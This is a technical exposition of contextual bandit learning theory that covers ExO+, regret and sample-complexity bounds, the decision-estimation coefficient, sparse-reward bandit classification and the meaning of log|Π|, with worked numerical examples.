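The lemma requires no bound on the size of ξ. Dividing exp(L_t(π)) by its average gives a quantity whose average is 1 however large ξ is, provided the original average is finite. The usual proofs of Azuma's and Freedman's inequalities also begin with the average of an exponential, but they then replace it with a simpler expression that involves B or the variance. That replacement is valid only for terms of limited size. The lemma instead keeps the average exponential in the error term.

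Large values of ξ still do harm through the error term. In the round before EXP3's unlucky visit, the error term for article 1 is around −10^52. The sum of the error terms is then far below 2·log(|Π|/δ), so the lemma is true but gives no useful bound on the regret. ExO+ avoids this because solving its minimax problem never yields such a ξ.

### What the error term counts

A bound of order log|Π| also appears in a classical result about a much easier problem, where the learner sees the correct answer after every round and some policy in the class is never wrong. The learner can follow the majority of the policies that have made no mistakes so far. Each mistake by the learner rules out at least half of these policies, so it makes at most log₂|Π| mistakes, or 20 for 2^20 policies.

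The lemma for ExO+ looks similar, but its error term measures how much share a policy can expect to gain, with a deduction for randomness, instead of counting mistakes. In the first round of the four-policy example, the error term of π₄ was 0.3125·D − 0.0625, where D is the probability of a click on politics minus the probability of a click on sports. At D = 0.1, politics is the better article and the site's recommendation has a regret of 0.075 against π₄, but the error term is about −0.031. It is negative because the difference between the articles is too small to make up for the random changes in the shares.

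The error term can also be zero while the learner does badly. A site that never updates its weights has ξ = 0 and an error term of 0 in every round, however many clicks it loses.

The lemma doesn't limit the positive terms on their own, because negative terms can cancel them. Suppose half of 100,000 visitors are older and half are younger, and a policy has an error term of 0.1 for each older visitor and −0.1 for each younger one. The positive terms add up to 5,000, but the whole sum is 0. The sum also has no lower limit, and it can keep falling throughout the run if the policy keeps doing worse than the site's recommendations.

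## How does the error bound become a regret bound?

The objective Γ of the minimax problem connects the error terms to lost clicks. Rearranging its definition gives, for any comparison policy π*,

regret of p_t against π* = Γ_t + γ·Err_t(π*).

Here Γ_t is the value of the objective for the current visitor's true model and the action π*(x_t), so it is at most the minimax value for the current w_t. Let V be the largest such value over all possible w. Erez and colleagues add up the identity over all rounds and apply their lemma to the error terms. With probability at least 1 − δ, this gives

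total regret of p_1, …, p_T against every π in Π ≤ T·V + 2γ·log(|Π|/δ).

A larger γ lowers V but raises the second term, so the bound depends on how fast V falls as γ grows.

The simple rule from the two-article example, which recommends p = w and shows each article half the time, gives a first regret bound. Let c be the amount by which the rule raises or lowers the score of the article shown. If (e^c − e^(−c))/2 = 1/γ, the click probabilities cancel as before, and the worst case of Γ is at most √(γ² + 1) − γ for every w, which is less than 1/(2γ). With four policies, T = 100,000 visitors and δ = 0.05, the bound is therefore T/(2γ) + 2γ·log 80. The two terms are equal at γ ≈ 75.5, where they add up to about 1,320 clicks.

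This regret compares click probabilities rather than actual clicks. Foster and colleagues note that standard tail bounds convert it into regret measured in actual clicks, adding a term of order √(T·log(|Π|/δ)).

### Recommended and displayed articles

The 1,320 clicks in this example are what the site would have lost by following its recommendations. It actually showed each article to half of the visitors, which can lose far more. Suppose every visitor clicks on politics with probability 0.6 and on sports with probability 0.2, and one of the policies always shows politics. The site then averages 0.4 clicks per visitor instead of the 0.6 that policy would get, and loses about 20,000 clicks over the run.

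The theorem of Erez and colleagues also bounds only the loss of the recommended distribution p, not that of the played distribution q. Bounding the regret of the run itself requires p = q, and this extra constraint on the minimax problem can raise V.

For sample complexity, a bound on p is enough. After dividing by T and allowing for the difference between the visitors in the run and fresh ones, Erez and colleagues find that the average reward of the output policy is within

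V + 2γ·log(|Π|/δ)/T + O(√(log(1/δ)/T))

of the best in Π. (Their theorem has 4γ in the middle term, but their proof gives 2γ.)

### The decision-estimation coefficient

V is hard to calculate directly because the minimax problem involves the weight function ξ and every possible w. The decision-estimation coefficient (DEC), which Foster, Kakade, Qian and Rakhlin introduced in 2021 for stochastic problems, involves neither. It needs a measure of how easily the learner can tell two models apart, and squared Hellinger distance serves this purpose. For two distributions P and Q of an observation o,

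D²(P, Q) = Σ_o (√P(o) − √Q(o))².

The distance is 0 if the distributions are equal and 2 if they share no possible observation. It is about 0.0001 for click rates of 50% and 51%, and about 0.0017 for 1% and 2%. Both pairs differ by one percentage point, but the second distance is larger because it is much easier to notice when the rate of a rare event doubles.

Foster and colleagues (2022) use this definition, while Erez and colleagues (2026) halve the sum so that the maximum is 1. The DEC at γ in the 2022 paper therefore equals the DEC at 2γ in the 2026 paper. We use the 2022 scale.

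Let M(a) be the distribution of the observation after action a under model M, and let a_M be the best action under M. The DEC of a model class is

DEC_γ = max over M̄ of min over p, q of max over M of [Σ_a p(a)·(f_M(a_M) − f_M(a)) − γ·Σ_a q(a)·D²(M(a), M̄(a))].

The reference model M̄ is roughly the learner's current best guess. The first sum is the regret of the recommendation if M is the true model, and the second is the information the learner gains about the difference between M and M̄. The DEC is high if some model causes high regret but looks like M̄ under every action the learner can reasonably play.

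Suppose p = q, and the reference model has click rates of 30% for sports and 20% for politics. If the site always shows sports, the true rate for politics could be 100%. The site would never notice, and its regret would be 0.7. Showing both articles equally often prevents this, but loses 0.05 clicks per visitor if the reference model is correct. A good compromise is to show an article less often the worse it looks:

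p(a) = 1/(λ + 2γ·g(a)),

where g(a) is the gap between the best reference rate and that of a, and λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. This rule is known as inverse gap weighting. In the example, it shows politics to 29% of visitors at γ = 10 and to 5% at γ = 100.

For ordinary bandits, the same rule proves that DEC_γ ≤ A/γ. Let Δ(a) be the true average reward of a minus its reference value. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so Δ(a)² is at most the squared Hellinger distance for a. The regret under M equals

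Δ(a_M) − g(a_M) − Σ_a p(a)·Δ(a) + Σ_a p(a)·g(a).

We use half of the information term against Δ(a_M) and half against the sum with Δ(a). Maximising the resulting quadratics gives

- Δ(a_M) − (γ/2)·p(a_M)·Δ(a_M)² ≤ 1/(2γ·p(a_M)) = λ/(2γ) + g(a_M),
- −Σ_a p(a)·Δ(a) − (γ/2)·Σ_a p(a)·Δ(a)² ≤ 1/(2γ).

The two occurrences of g(a_M) cancel. The last sum in the regret is at most (A − 1)/(2γ), since the best reference action contributes nothing and every other action contributes at most 1/(2γ). λ is at most A, so the total is at most A/(2γ) + 1/(2γ) + (A − 1)/(2γ) = A/γ. Foster and colleagues cite the same upper bound and a lower bound of A/(64γ) for γ ≥ A/3.

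If p and q may differ, the learner can play uniformly at random and recommend the best reference action. A similar calculation gives A/(2γ), so the second distribution helps by only a constant factor in ordinary bandits. It helps much more when few actions are rewarded.

### From the minimax problem to the coefficient

Foster and colleagues prove that V is at most the DEC at γ/8, provided that every mixture of models in the class also belongs to it. The proof begins by exchanging the order of play. The adversary now moves first and announces a probability distribution over pairs of a model M and a comparison action a*. A minimax theorem shows that the learner gains nothing from this, because a change of variables makes the objective convex. (The theorem also needs bounded weight functions, but the bound can grow without limit afterwards.)

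A learner who knows the adversary's distribution can update its beliefs with Bayes' rule. After playing a and observing o, let m(b) be the probability that b is the comparison action. The average exponential in the objective is now a product:

(Σ_b w(b)·e^(ξ(b))) · (Σ_b m(b)·e^(−ξ(b))).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this product is at least (Σ_b √(w(b)·m(b)))². The learner reaches this minimum by choosing

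ξ(b) = ½·log(m(b)/w(b)).

It raises the score of an action if, given the observation, the action is more likely to be the comparison action than its weight suggests. The sum of square roots equals 1 − D²(w, m)/2, so the best possible error term for this observation is 1 − (1 − D²(w, m)/2)². That number lies between D²(w, m)/2 and D²(w, m), which proves a lemma of Foster and colleagues relating Hellinger distance to exponential averages:

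½·D²(P, Q) ≤ max over g of {1 − E_P[e^g]·E_Q[e^(−g)]} ≤ D²(P, Q).

The objective is therefore at most the expected regret minus γ/2 times the average of D²(w, m). This average measures how far the beliefs m are from the weights w, whereas information gain should measure how far they are from the learner's earlier beliefs m₀. The triangle inequality and the convexity of squared Hellinger distance imply that the average of D²(m₀, m) is at most four times the average of D²(w, m), so replacing D²(w, m) with D²(m₀, m) in the bound changes γ/2 to γ/8.

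The last step moves from beliefs about actions to observations. Let M̄ be the average of all models under the adversary's distribution, and let M_{a*} be the average of only those paired with a*. By Bayes' rule, the average distance between m and m₀ equals the average distance between M_{a*} and M̄ for the action played. The objective now has the same form as the DEC at γ/8, with M̄ as the reference model and M_{a*} as the true one. Hence

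V ≤ DEC_{γ/8}.

Erez and colleagues state this inequality with their own scale for the distance. With that scale, the argument would even give γ/4. Going through the DEC loses only constant factors, because two theorems of Foster and colleagues together imply that V is at least DEC_{4γ} when p = q.

### Choosing γ

For ordinary bandits with p = q, the DEC at γ/8 is at most 8A/γ. With probability at least 1 − δ, then,

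regret ≤ 8·A·T/γ + 2γ·log(|Π|/δ).

The two terms are equal at γ = 2·√(A·T/log(|Π|/δ)), which gives

regret ≤ 8·√(A·T·log(|Π|/δ)).

With ten articles, 100,000 visitors, a million policies and δ = 0.01, the best γ is about 466 and the bound is about 34,300 clicks, compared with 25,750 for EXP4.P and 12,530 for EXP4-IX. So for ordinary bandits the general theory recovers the known rate with a worse constant. Halving γ raises the bound by only 25%, so the exact choice matters little.

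The theory is more useful when the model class has structure that EXP4 does not use. For linear bandits whose actions have d-dimensional feature vectors, Foster and colleagues bound the DEC by d/(4γ), regardless of the number of actions. If Π now stands for the set of actions, the regret is of order √(d·T·log(|Π|/δ)), whereas a bound for unstructured bandits would have |Π| in place of the factor d.

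### What an adversary gains from mixtures

The condition that mixtures belong to the class matters because an adversary can create them. Suppose the adversary tosses a coin in each round to choose between two models. The learner's observations then have the same distribution as if a single fixed model, the average of the two, had produced them. So a learner that can handle every adversary must also handle every mixture as a fixed model. The converse, which Foster and colleagues find more surprising, is that a low DEC for the mixtures is enough for low regret even against adversaries who react to the learner.

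This condition does not restrict ordinary bandits, because a mixture of two reward distributions is again a reward distribution. It does not restrict linear bandits either, because an average of linear functions is linear. Erez and colleagues require the condition even for independent draws from a fixed distribution, because a visitor's profile may appear only once, and ExO+ then cannot learn that visitor's model.

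Reinforcement learning can lose a great deal. In a tabular Markov decision process, there are S states and A actions, and an episode lasts H steps. In each step the learner's action determines the chances of each reward and of each next state. If the process is the same in every episode, the DEC is at most a polynomial in S, A and H divided by γ, and the regret is of order √T with a polynomial factor. If an adversary can change the process between episodes, Foster and colleagues show that the DEC is at least

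A^(min{S−1, H}) / (24γ) for γ ≥ A^(min{S−1, H})/6.

The proof uses a kind of combination lock, adapted from a 2021 paper by Kwon and colleagues. A two-step version shows the difficulty. In the first process, the right first action leads to a second room and any wrong one leads to a dead end. In the second process, these outcomes are swapped. The adversary tosses a fair coin before each episode to choose the process, so the learner reaches the second room half the time whatever it does. The final reward is 1 with probability 1/2, or slightly higher in the first process if both actions were right.

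Only the complete code of two actions produces any evidence, and there are A² codes to try. If the first process applied in every episode, a dead end would immediately rule out a first action, and the learner could find the code one step at a time. With ten actions and six steps, that means about 60 candidates instead of a million. (Longer locks need one process for each step, so that progress looks the same at every stage.)

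### The lower bound and its condition on the tail

Foster and colleagues also prove that the DEC of the mixtures limits what any algorithm can achieve. For every algorithm there is an adversary, with a strategy fixed in advance, such that

E[regret] + √(E[max(regret, 0)²]) ≥ C·T·DEC′_γ − O(√T)

for every γ above order √T, up to a logarithmic factor. C is a positive constant, and DEC′ is the DEC of the mixtures when M must be close to M̄ in one respect: its best average reward may exceed that of M̄ by at most order γ/T, again up to a logarithm. This restriction does not change the rate for most of the model classes that researchers commonly study.

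The proof starts from how often the algorithm makes each decision when run on a reference model M̄. By the definition of the DEC, there is another model M that produces observations similar to those from M̄ but under which these frequencies would cause high regret. The observations don't reliably distinguish the two models, so the algorithm must have high regret on at least one of them. The adversary then imitates that model by drawing from the corresponding mixture.

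The left side has a square root because similar observations don't guarantee similar average regret. If regret is very large in a few rare runs, a small change in their probability can change the average a lot. The inequality therefore doesn't rule out an algorithm with low average regret but very large regret in occasional runs.

To exclude such algorithms, Foster and colleagues consider those that satisfy

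P(regret ≥ z) ≤ R²/z² for every z > 0,

which they call sub-Chebychev with parameter R. For these algorithms, R must be at least of order T·DEC′_γ, up to logarithmic factors and a term of order √T. ExO+ with δ = 1/T² satisfies the condition with R close to its own regret bound. EXP3 satisfies it only if R grows in proportion to T, since its regret can be about T/4 in a fixed fraction of runs.

For ordinary bandits without contexts, the lower bound is of order √(A·T) and the upper bound is of order √(A·T·log A), ignoring factors logarithmic in T. The DEC accounts for the factor A but not for the logarithm of the number of alternatives. Whether that logarithm is necessary is a separate question.

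A coarser result needs no condition on the tail. Suppose the set of decisions is finite and the class contains a model in which all decisions have the same average reward. Then some algorithm has expected regret of order T^b, with b < 1, against every adversary if and only if the DEC of the mixtures falls at least as fast as some negative power of γ. Both lower bounds assume that the learner observes its reward, but the upper bound doesn't, so it also covers partial monitoring.

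### Fixed transitions and changing rewards

Many problems lie between a fixed environment and one that an adversary can change completely. *An Improved Model-Free Decision-Estimation Coefficient with Applications in Adversarial MDPs* (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, 2025) studies one such class, hybrid Markov decision processes, in which the adversary can change the rewards between episodes but not the transitions between states. The combination lock no longer works in this setting, because a wrong action leads to the same dead end in every episode.

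The analysis builds on an earlier 2025 paper by the same authors and on work by Chen and Rakhlin. It sorts the possible models into information sets, each with a single comparison policy. The adversary commits to one set at the start and may then use any model from that set in each round. The expected regret is at most the sum of the minimax values of the rounds plus γ times the logarithm of the number of sets.

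With one set for each policy, the adversary is unrestricted and the logarithmic term is log|Π|, as in ExO+. With one set for each model, the environment is fixed and the term is the logarithm of the number of models, which can be far larger. Smaller sets lower the minimax values by giving the adversary less freedom, but the learner has more of them to tell apart.

Model-free methods use sets of intermediate size. In a fixed environment, they group models with the same value function, meaning the same expected future reward for every state and action under the best policy. The learner still knows the model class, but the regret bound depends on the number of value functions instead of the number of models.

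An earlier model-free version of the DEC relied on optimism, which means acting as if the highest values still consistent with the data were true. Liu and colleagues' first extension of this approach to hybrid problems required the learner to see the full reward function after each episode, because the optimistic update needs an explicit estimate of it. Their new coefficient, Dig-DEC, uses only information gain and gives the first model-free regret bounds for hybrid problems with bandit feedback and several general types of transitions.

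The new method also improves some bounds for fixed environments. With better estimates of the value functions, the regret bound falls from order T^(3/4) to T^(2/3) in one setting and from T^(5/6) to T^(7/9) in another. For Bellman-complete classes, in which the standard update of a value function always gives another function in the class, the bound falls from T^(2/3) to √T.

The results for hybrid problems assume that rewards are linear in features the learner knows. If the features are unknown, the logarithm of the number of information sets can grow polynomially with the number of candidate feature maps. A 2024 algorithm for processes with low-rank transitions depends only logarithmically on that number. To learn the features, it first explores without using rewards. Liu and colleagues have not yet found a way to cover this case without such a separate phase.

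## How much data is saved when few actions are rewarded?

Suppose a program has to give each photograph one of 1,000 labels, and a human rater tells it only whether each guess is right. The photograph is the context, the labels are the actions, and the reward is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the other 999. Researchers call this problem bandit multiclass classification. *PAC Learning with Bandit Feedback* (Hanneke, Meng and colleagues, 2026) notes that asking a rater "is this a horse?" is much quicker than asking them to pick from a long list. In other cases no better feedback exists, as in the paper's example of a drug trial where each patient responds to exactly one of the available drugs.

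In this problem, only one action can earn a reward in each round. More generally, rewards are s-sparse if the rewards of all A actions in a round add up to at most s. An online shop has sparse rewards too, since a customer would buy only a few of its thousands of products.

The bounds for ordinary bandits do not use sparsity. Uniform guessing takes order A/ε² rounds to find a policy within ε of the best, up to the factor log(|Π|/δ) that multiplies most of the sample sizes in this section. A correct guess shows that every other label is wrong, but only one guess in A is correct. A learner that always sees the correct label needs order 1/ε² examples, and uniform guessing takes about A rounds to produce each one.

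### Why sparse rewards should need less data

A rough count for a single context suggests how much data could be saved. To estimate an action's average reward to within ε, a learner needs about (variance of the reward)/ε² trials. If a label is right with probability μ, its reward has variance μ(1 − μ), which is at most μ. These probabilities sum to at most s, so all the labels together need at most about s/ε² trials. With ε = 0.01, ten labels that are each right a tenth of the time need about 900 trials each, or 9,000 in total. A hundred labels that are each right one time in a hundred need about 99 trials each, or 9,900 in total.

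But the learner doesn't know in advance which labels are rarely right. It has to try each label about 1/ε times to tell whether it is right with probability ε or never right, which adds about A/ε trials.

Proving such a bound for contexts and policy classes was harder. Erez, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Rates for Bandit PAC Multiclass Classification*, removed A from the leading term for classification. Erez and Koren (2025), in *From Contextual Combinatorial Semi-Bandits to Bandit List Classification*, extended this to s-sparse rewards, and Erez and colleagues (2026) reached the sum that the rough count suggests.

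| Result | Bound | Value for A = 1,000, s = 1, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard methods | A/ε² | 10^7 |
| 2025 | s/ε² + A^9 | 10^27 |
| 2026 | s/ε² + A/ε | 1.1 × 10^5 |

With 1,000 labels, the 2025 bound improves on the standard one only if ε is below about 10^(−12). (For classification, Erez and Koren reduced A^9 to A^7, which still requires ε below about 10^(−9).)

The high power of A comes from the search for a good way to explore. Suppose the learner guesses by drawing a policy from some distribution over Π, and let W(x, y) be the probability that this policy gives photograph x its correct label y. The importance-weighted estimate of a policy π then has a variance of at most the average of 1/W(x, y) over the photographs that π labels correctly, counting the others as 0. The 2024 and 2025 algorithms look for the distribution that minimises the average of −log W(x, y). At the minimum,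 moving a little probability to any policy π cannot reduce this average further. Writing 1{π(x) = y} for a number that is 1 if π is right and 0 if not, this means that

E[(1{π(x) = y} − W(x, y)) / W(x, y)] ≤ 0, and so E[1{π(x) = y} / W(x, y)] ≤ 1.

So there is a distribution that keeps the variance at or below 1 for every policy, however many labels there are, but the learner has to find it from data. Erez and Koren's proof requires finding the minimum to an accuracy of order 1/A². The number of samples grows as A^5 divided by the square of that accuracy, which gives A^9. They suspected this was a weakness of the method and conjectured that the right term was A/ε.

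### The decision-estimation coefficient of sparse rewards

Erez and colleagues proved the conjecture in two ways. The first uses ExO+, so they only had to bound the DEC of the class of sparse models. This class contains every model in which the average squared rewards of the A actions add up to at most s. It contains all mixtures of its members, as the general theorem requires.

For ordinary bandits, the proof used the fact that the squared difference between two average rewards is at most the squared Hellinger distance D². A better inequality holds when rewards are rare. Let P and Q be the reward distributions of action a under the true model M and the reference model M̄, and let v(a) be the average squared reward under M̄. Then

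f_M(a) − f_M̄(a) = Σ_r r·(√P(r) − √Q(r))·(√P(r) + √Q(r)).

We can write the last factor as 2√Q(r) + (√P(r) − √Q(r)) and split the sum in two. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the first part is at most 2√(v(a)·D²(a)) in size. The second part is at most D²(a), because no reward exceeds 1. Hence

|f_M(a) − f_M̄(a)| ≤ 2√(v(a)·D²(a)) + D²(a).

If the reference click rate is 1% and the true rate is 2%, the difference is 0.01. The old inequality bounds this difference by 0.042, and the new one bounds it by 0.0101.

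The learner now plays

q(a) = (1/A)·(1 − C/(2s)) + v(a)/(2s), where C = Σ_a v(a) ≤ s.

This mixes uniform play with play in proportion to each action's average squared reward. It makes q(a) at least 1/(2A) and also at least v(a)/(2s). Let I = Σ_a q(a)·D²(a) be the information the learner gains. Since D²(a) is at most I/q(a), we have

v(a)·D²(a) ≤ 2s·I and D²(a) ≤ 2A·I.

The factor v(a) cancels because the learner plays an action more often when its reward varies more. Every average reward therefore differs from its reference value by at most 2√(2s·I) + 2A·I.

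If the learner recommends the best action under M̄, its regret is at most twice this difference. The quantity inside the DEC is then at most

4√(2s·I) − (γ − 4A)·I.

For γ ≥ 8A the bracket is at least γ/2, and maximising over I gives DEC_γ ≤ 16s/γ. Erez and colleagues state the bound as 64s/γ for γ ≥ 32A, using their own scale for the distance. The bound for ordinary bandits was A/γ.

The A/ε term comes from the condition that γ be at least of order A. To bring the output policy's loss down to ε, γ must also be at least of order s/ε. The number of rounds is of order γ/ε, which is the larger of s/ε² and A/ε up to a constant.

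The constants matter at realistic sizes. With A = 1,000, s = 1 and ε = 0.01, the argument above gives a bound of about 1.6 × 10^7 rounds times log(|Π|/δ), ignoring a small term for the difference between past and fresh contexts. The earlier bound for uniform exploration is about 1.6 × 10^8 rounds times nearly the same logarithm. The guaranteed saving is therefore about tenfold, while the formulas without constants would give ninetyfold.

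### Exploring with Hedge

The second algorithm of Erez and colleagues doesn't solve any minimax problems. It first builds a distribution for exploring and then uses it to evaluate every policy. The first phase has T₁ rounds, where T₁ is of order (A/ε)·log(|Π|/δ). It runs Hedge over the policies and builds up a list of them. In each round the learner

1. plays a uniformly random action a_t and observes its reward,
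2. draws a policy from the Hedge weights and adds it to the list,
3. multiplies the weight of every policy that chooses a_t for this context by exp(u_t/(2A)), where u_t = r_t(a_t)²/Q_t(x_t, a_t).

Here Q_t(x, a) = ½·(1/A + N_t(x, a)/T₁), and N_t(x, a) is the number of policies on the list before round t that choose a for context x. With 1,000 labels, u_t is 2,000 for a correct label that no policy on the list has chosen. If T₁/2 policies on the list choose it, u_t is only about 4. Hedge therefore favours policies that are right where the list so far is wrong. The idea comes from *Sample Complexity of Agnostic Multiclass Classification* (Cohen, Erez and colleagues, 2025), which used a similar procedure to narrow down the possible labels when the learner sees the correct ones.

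In the second phase, the learner plays a uniformly random action half the time and otherwise follows a random policy from the finished list. Its probability of playing a in context x is Q(x, a), which has the same formula as Q_t but counts the whole list. The importance-weighted estimate of a policy's reward then has a variance of at most

B(π) = E[r(π(x))² / Q(x, π(x))].

Three steps bound B(π), at least on average over runs.

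First, a uniformly random action matches π's choice with probability 1/A, and Q_t never decreases as the list gets longer. So the values of u_t that π collects in the first phase have an expected sum of at least T₁·B(π)/A.

Second, the policies that Hedge draws can't collect much in total. For a fixed context and action a, Q_t is at least k/(2T₁) when the k-th policy that chooses a joins the list, provided that T₁ ≥ A. The contributions for this action are thus at most 2T₁·r(a)² times the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is at most 1 + log T₁. Summing over the actions and dividing by A for the random play gives a total of at most (2s·T₁/A)·(1 + log T₁).

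Third, by a standard bound for Hedge, no policy collects more than twice the expected total of Hedge's own draws plus 2A·log|Π|. Combining the three steps gives

B(π) ≤ 4s·(1 + log T₁) + 2A²·log|Π|/T₁.

The right-hand side is about 80 for a million policies, 1,000 labels, ε = 0.01 and T₁ = (A/ε)·log|Π|. The variance can be close to 1,000 under uniform guessing. Erez and colleagues also prove a similar bound that holds with high probability.

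The low variance helps because of Bernstein's inequality, which bounds the error of an average of n independent terms using their variance as well as their largest possible size. No estimate here exceeds 2A. With a union bound over the class, the error is of order

√(B·log(|Π|/δ)/n) + A·log(|Π|/δ)/n,

where B is the bound on the variance. With B of order s + εA, up to logarithms, this falls to ε after order (s/ε² + A/ε)·log(|Π|/δ) rounds. The learner then outputs the policy with the highest estimate.

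That policy is always a member of Π, unlike the output of ExO+, and using it on a new context takes a single evaluation instead of solving T minimax problems. The Hedge method's updates are also explicit formulas, but its analysis covers only sparse rewards, while ExO+ applies to any convex model class with a low DEC.

The Hedge method also extends to choosing several actions at once. If a shop shows m products and observes which ones the customer buys, the bound becomes s·min(s, m)/ε² + A·min(s, m)/(m·ε), up to logarithms. With s = 1, showing ten products instead of one divides the second term by ten. For classification with an infinite policy class, the Natarajan dimension can replace log|Π| as the measure of the class's size.

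### Why the term A/ε is necessary

Erez and Koren proved that s/ε² is unavoidable for small ε, up to logarithmic factors, even with a single context. Their example uses actions with nearly equal rewards, as in the rough count above. To show that A/ε is also unavoidable, Erez and colleagues use an example with two contexts. The first is rare, and in it exactly one action, chosen at random in advance, earns a reward of 1. In the second, no action earns a reward. The policy class contains all A² policies.

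Let the rare context have probability 2ε. Erez and colleagues use ε, but then a policy that always chooses wrongly in that context loses exactly ε and still counts as a success. With 2ε, a policy that loses at most ε has to choose the right action there at least half the time. Each visit to the context rules out only one wrong action, so with A actions the learner needs about 3A/4 visits to succeed with probability 3/4. With 1,000 actions and ε = 0.01, that is about 750 visits, or about 37,500 rounds, since the context appears in one round out of fifty. If the learner saw the rewards of all actions, it would need only one visit, which would occur within about 70 rounds with probability 3/4.

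The problem is hard when the learner must search through many labels for a context that rarely appears. Zhang, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Bandit Multiclass PAC Learning*, consider a class of A policies, one of which is always right, where each policy gives the same label to every context. Every round tests a policy, so with 1,000 labels the learner needs exactly 749 rounds for a success probability of 3/4, however small ε is. A/ε is therefore a worst case over policy classes. When some policy in the class is always right, Hanneke and colleagues show that, for all but trivial classes, the sample complexity is a certain dimension of the class divided by ε, up to logarithmic factors. Roughly, this dimension is the sum, over several contexts, of the number of alternative labels that remain possible for each context when the labels of the others are known.

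The search is much shorter if the learner can ask whether the right action belongs to any set it chooses. *PAC Learning with Query Feedback* (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026) studies this kind of feedback for labels. In the two-context example, the learner can halve the possibilities at each visit, so ten visits are enough for 1,000 actions. Ten visits take about 500 rounds on average.

When some policy is always right, full feedback needs only order 1/ε examples, so not seeing the correct label can therefore multiply the data needed by order A. When no policy is perfect, full feedback already needs order 1/ε² examples. The extra A/ε from right-or-wrong feedback is smaller than this when ε is below 1/A, so it adds relatively little to the data needed.

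### Why regret does not fall in the same way

Both algorithms play many actions that are probably wrong, which adds to regret but not to sample complexity. Erez, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *The Real Price of Bandit Information in Multiclass Classification*, show that the best possible regret for classification is of order

min{|Π| + √T, √(A·T)},

up to logarithmic factors. The second expression is the rate of EXP4, which doesn't use sparsity. The first is lower only if |Π| is below about √(A·T), or equivalently if T is above about |Π|²/A. With a million policies and 1,000 labels, this takes a billion rounds. The threshold is at least |Π| whenever there are at least as many policies as labels.

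The proof of the lower bound uses C equally likely contexts and a default label that is right a third of the time in each of them. In one hidden context, some other label is right two thirds of the time. The policies choose the default everywhere except possibly in one context, so there are about C·A of them. A learner that always chooses the default loses 1/3 whenever the hidden context appears, or T/(3C) in total. A learner that searches for the hidden pair may have to try about C·A combinations, losing about 1/3 each time. The two losses are equal at C = √(T/A), where both are of order √(A·T). For example, with 1,000 labels and ten million rounds, C is 100 and each loss is about 33,000. (The full proof also spreads a small probability over the other labels, so that every context has a correct label in each round.)

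If only the final policy matters, reward lost during the search doesn't count. Ignoring the hidden pair makes the final policy worse by ε = 1/(3C), and the search takes on the order of C·A rounds, or A/ε.

The same example shows that the DEC proof depends on letting the recommended distribution p differ from the played distribution q. If a bound of order s/γ also held with p = q for γ of order A and above, ExO+ would have regret of order √(s·T·log(|Π|/δ)) + A·log(|Π|/δ). This would contradict the lower bound.

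The algorithm that achieves |Π| + √T regret adds a logarithmic barrier to the entropy regulariser of exponential weights. The barrier stops any policy's probability from more than doubling in one round, even when a correct guess produces a very large estimated reward. It also adds a term of order |Π|·log(|Π|·T) to the regret, so the method helps only with small policy classes or very long runs.

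## What does a logarithmic dependence mean for the amount of data needed?

Apart from the |Π| + √T rate for classification, the bounds for these methods depend on the size of the policy class only through log|Π|. This quantity is proportional to the number of bits it takes to name one policy in the class. With log₂|Π| binary digits we can give every policy its own number, and each digit adds log 2, or about 0.693, to the natural logarithm. For the policies that use two facts about a visitor, naming one of the 190 pairs of facts takes 7.6 bits. Naming one of ten articles for each of the four combinations of answers takes another 13.3. The total is 20.9 bits, which corresponds to log|Π| = 14.5. (Unequal starting weights amount to giving some policies shorter names than others.)

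Doubling the size of the class adds one bit, and squaring the size doubles the number of bits. The table shows the effect for ten articles. The third column uses the formula for uniform exploration, 4A·log(2|Π|/δ)/ε², with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, and the last column uses the EXP4 bound for 100,000 visitors.

| Policies | Bits | Visitors needed to find a good policy | Bound on expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
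| 10^6 | 19.9 | 7.0 million | 5,260 |
| 2 × 10^6 | 20.9 | 7.3 million | 5,390 |
| 10^12 | 39.9 | 12.5 million | 7,430 |

In the third column, each extra bit adds about 277,000 visitors, however large the class already is. Squaring the size of the class doesn't quite double the total, because the part that comes from δ stays the same. The regret bound grows with the square root of log|Π|, which also makes the number of visitors needed proportional to log|Π|. Regret per visitor is at most √(2A·log|Π|/T), which falls to ε after 2A·log|Π|/ε² visitors. A site that squares the size of its policy class must therefore run twice as long to get the same bound on regret per visitor.

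The amount of data needed to learn one bit depends on the problem. Foster and Rakhlin give an example in which one of A actions has an average reward of 1 and all the others have ½. With 1,000 actions, ten bits are enough to identify the good one. But playing a wrong action reveals nothing about which of the others is right, so the learner has to try them more or less one by one, and its regret is at least of order A (or T, if the run is shorter than that). No bound of order √(T·log A) is possible here. The factor A in the usual bounds reflects how slowly the learner gains information.

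### Two classes that are too large

The class of all rules on n contexts has A^n members, so log|Π| = n·log A. With ten articles and about a million visitor profiles, this is about 2.4 million. Uniform exploration then needs about 10^12 visitors, or 920,000 per profile. That is roughly as many as it would take to solve a separate problem for each profile, so the learner gains nothing from seeing the other profiles. The regret bound, √(2·A·T·n·log A), is also no better than the one for learning each context separately, up to logarithms. A better algorithm would not help much, because a learner that makes no assumptions needs a number of examples proportional to the number of contexts, by the no-free-lunch theorem that Foster and Rakhlin cite.

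In the more practical case of a neural network, 10^9 parameters of 16 bits each can represent at most 2^(1.6 × 10^10) policies, so log|Π| is at most about 1.1 × 10^10. The true value is somewhat lower because different parameter settings can compute the same function. For example, reordering the 1,000 units of a hidden layer doesn't change the function, but accounting for this removes only about 8,500 of the 16 billion bits. With ten articles, the EXP4 bound is larger than T until T reaches 2A·log|Π|, or about 220 billion visitors, which would take about 600 years at a million visitors a day.

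At ordinary sample sizes, the bound gives no information about whether the network would do well or badly. It holds for every possible distribution of visitors, and it starts from equal weights on all settings of the parameters, the vast majority of which no training procedure would produce.

Only the bits that the learner chooses using the bandit data count towards log|Π|, though. Foster and Rakhlin mention taking the features from the second-to-last layer of a network trained beforehand. With 100 such features and a 16-bit weight for each feature and article, the learner chooses 1,000 weights, so log|Π| is at most about 11,100. The EXP4 bound then drops below T after about 220,000 visitors.

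### How large should the class be?

A learner can have low regret even when the best policy in Π is poor. If Π contains a single policy, log|Π| is 0 and the learner has no regret, even if nobody ever clicks. Whether a larger class is worth the extra data it needs depends on how much better its best policy is.

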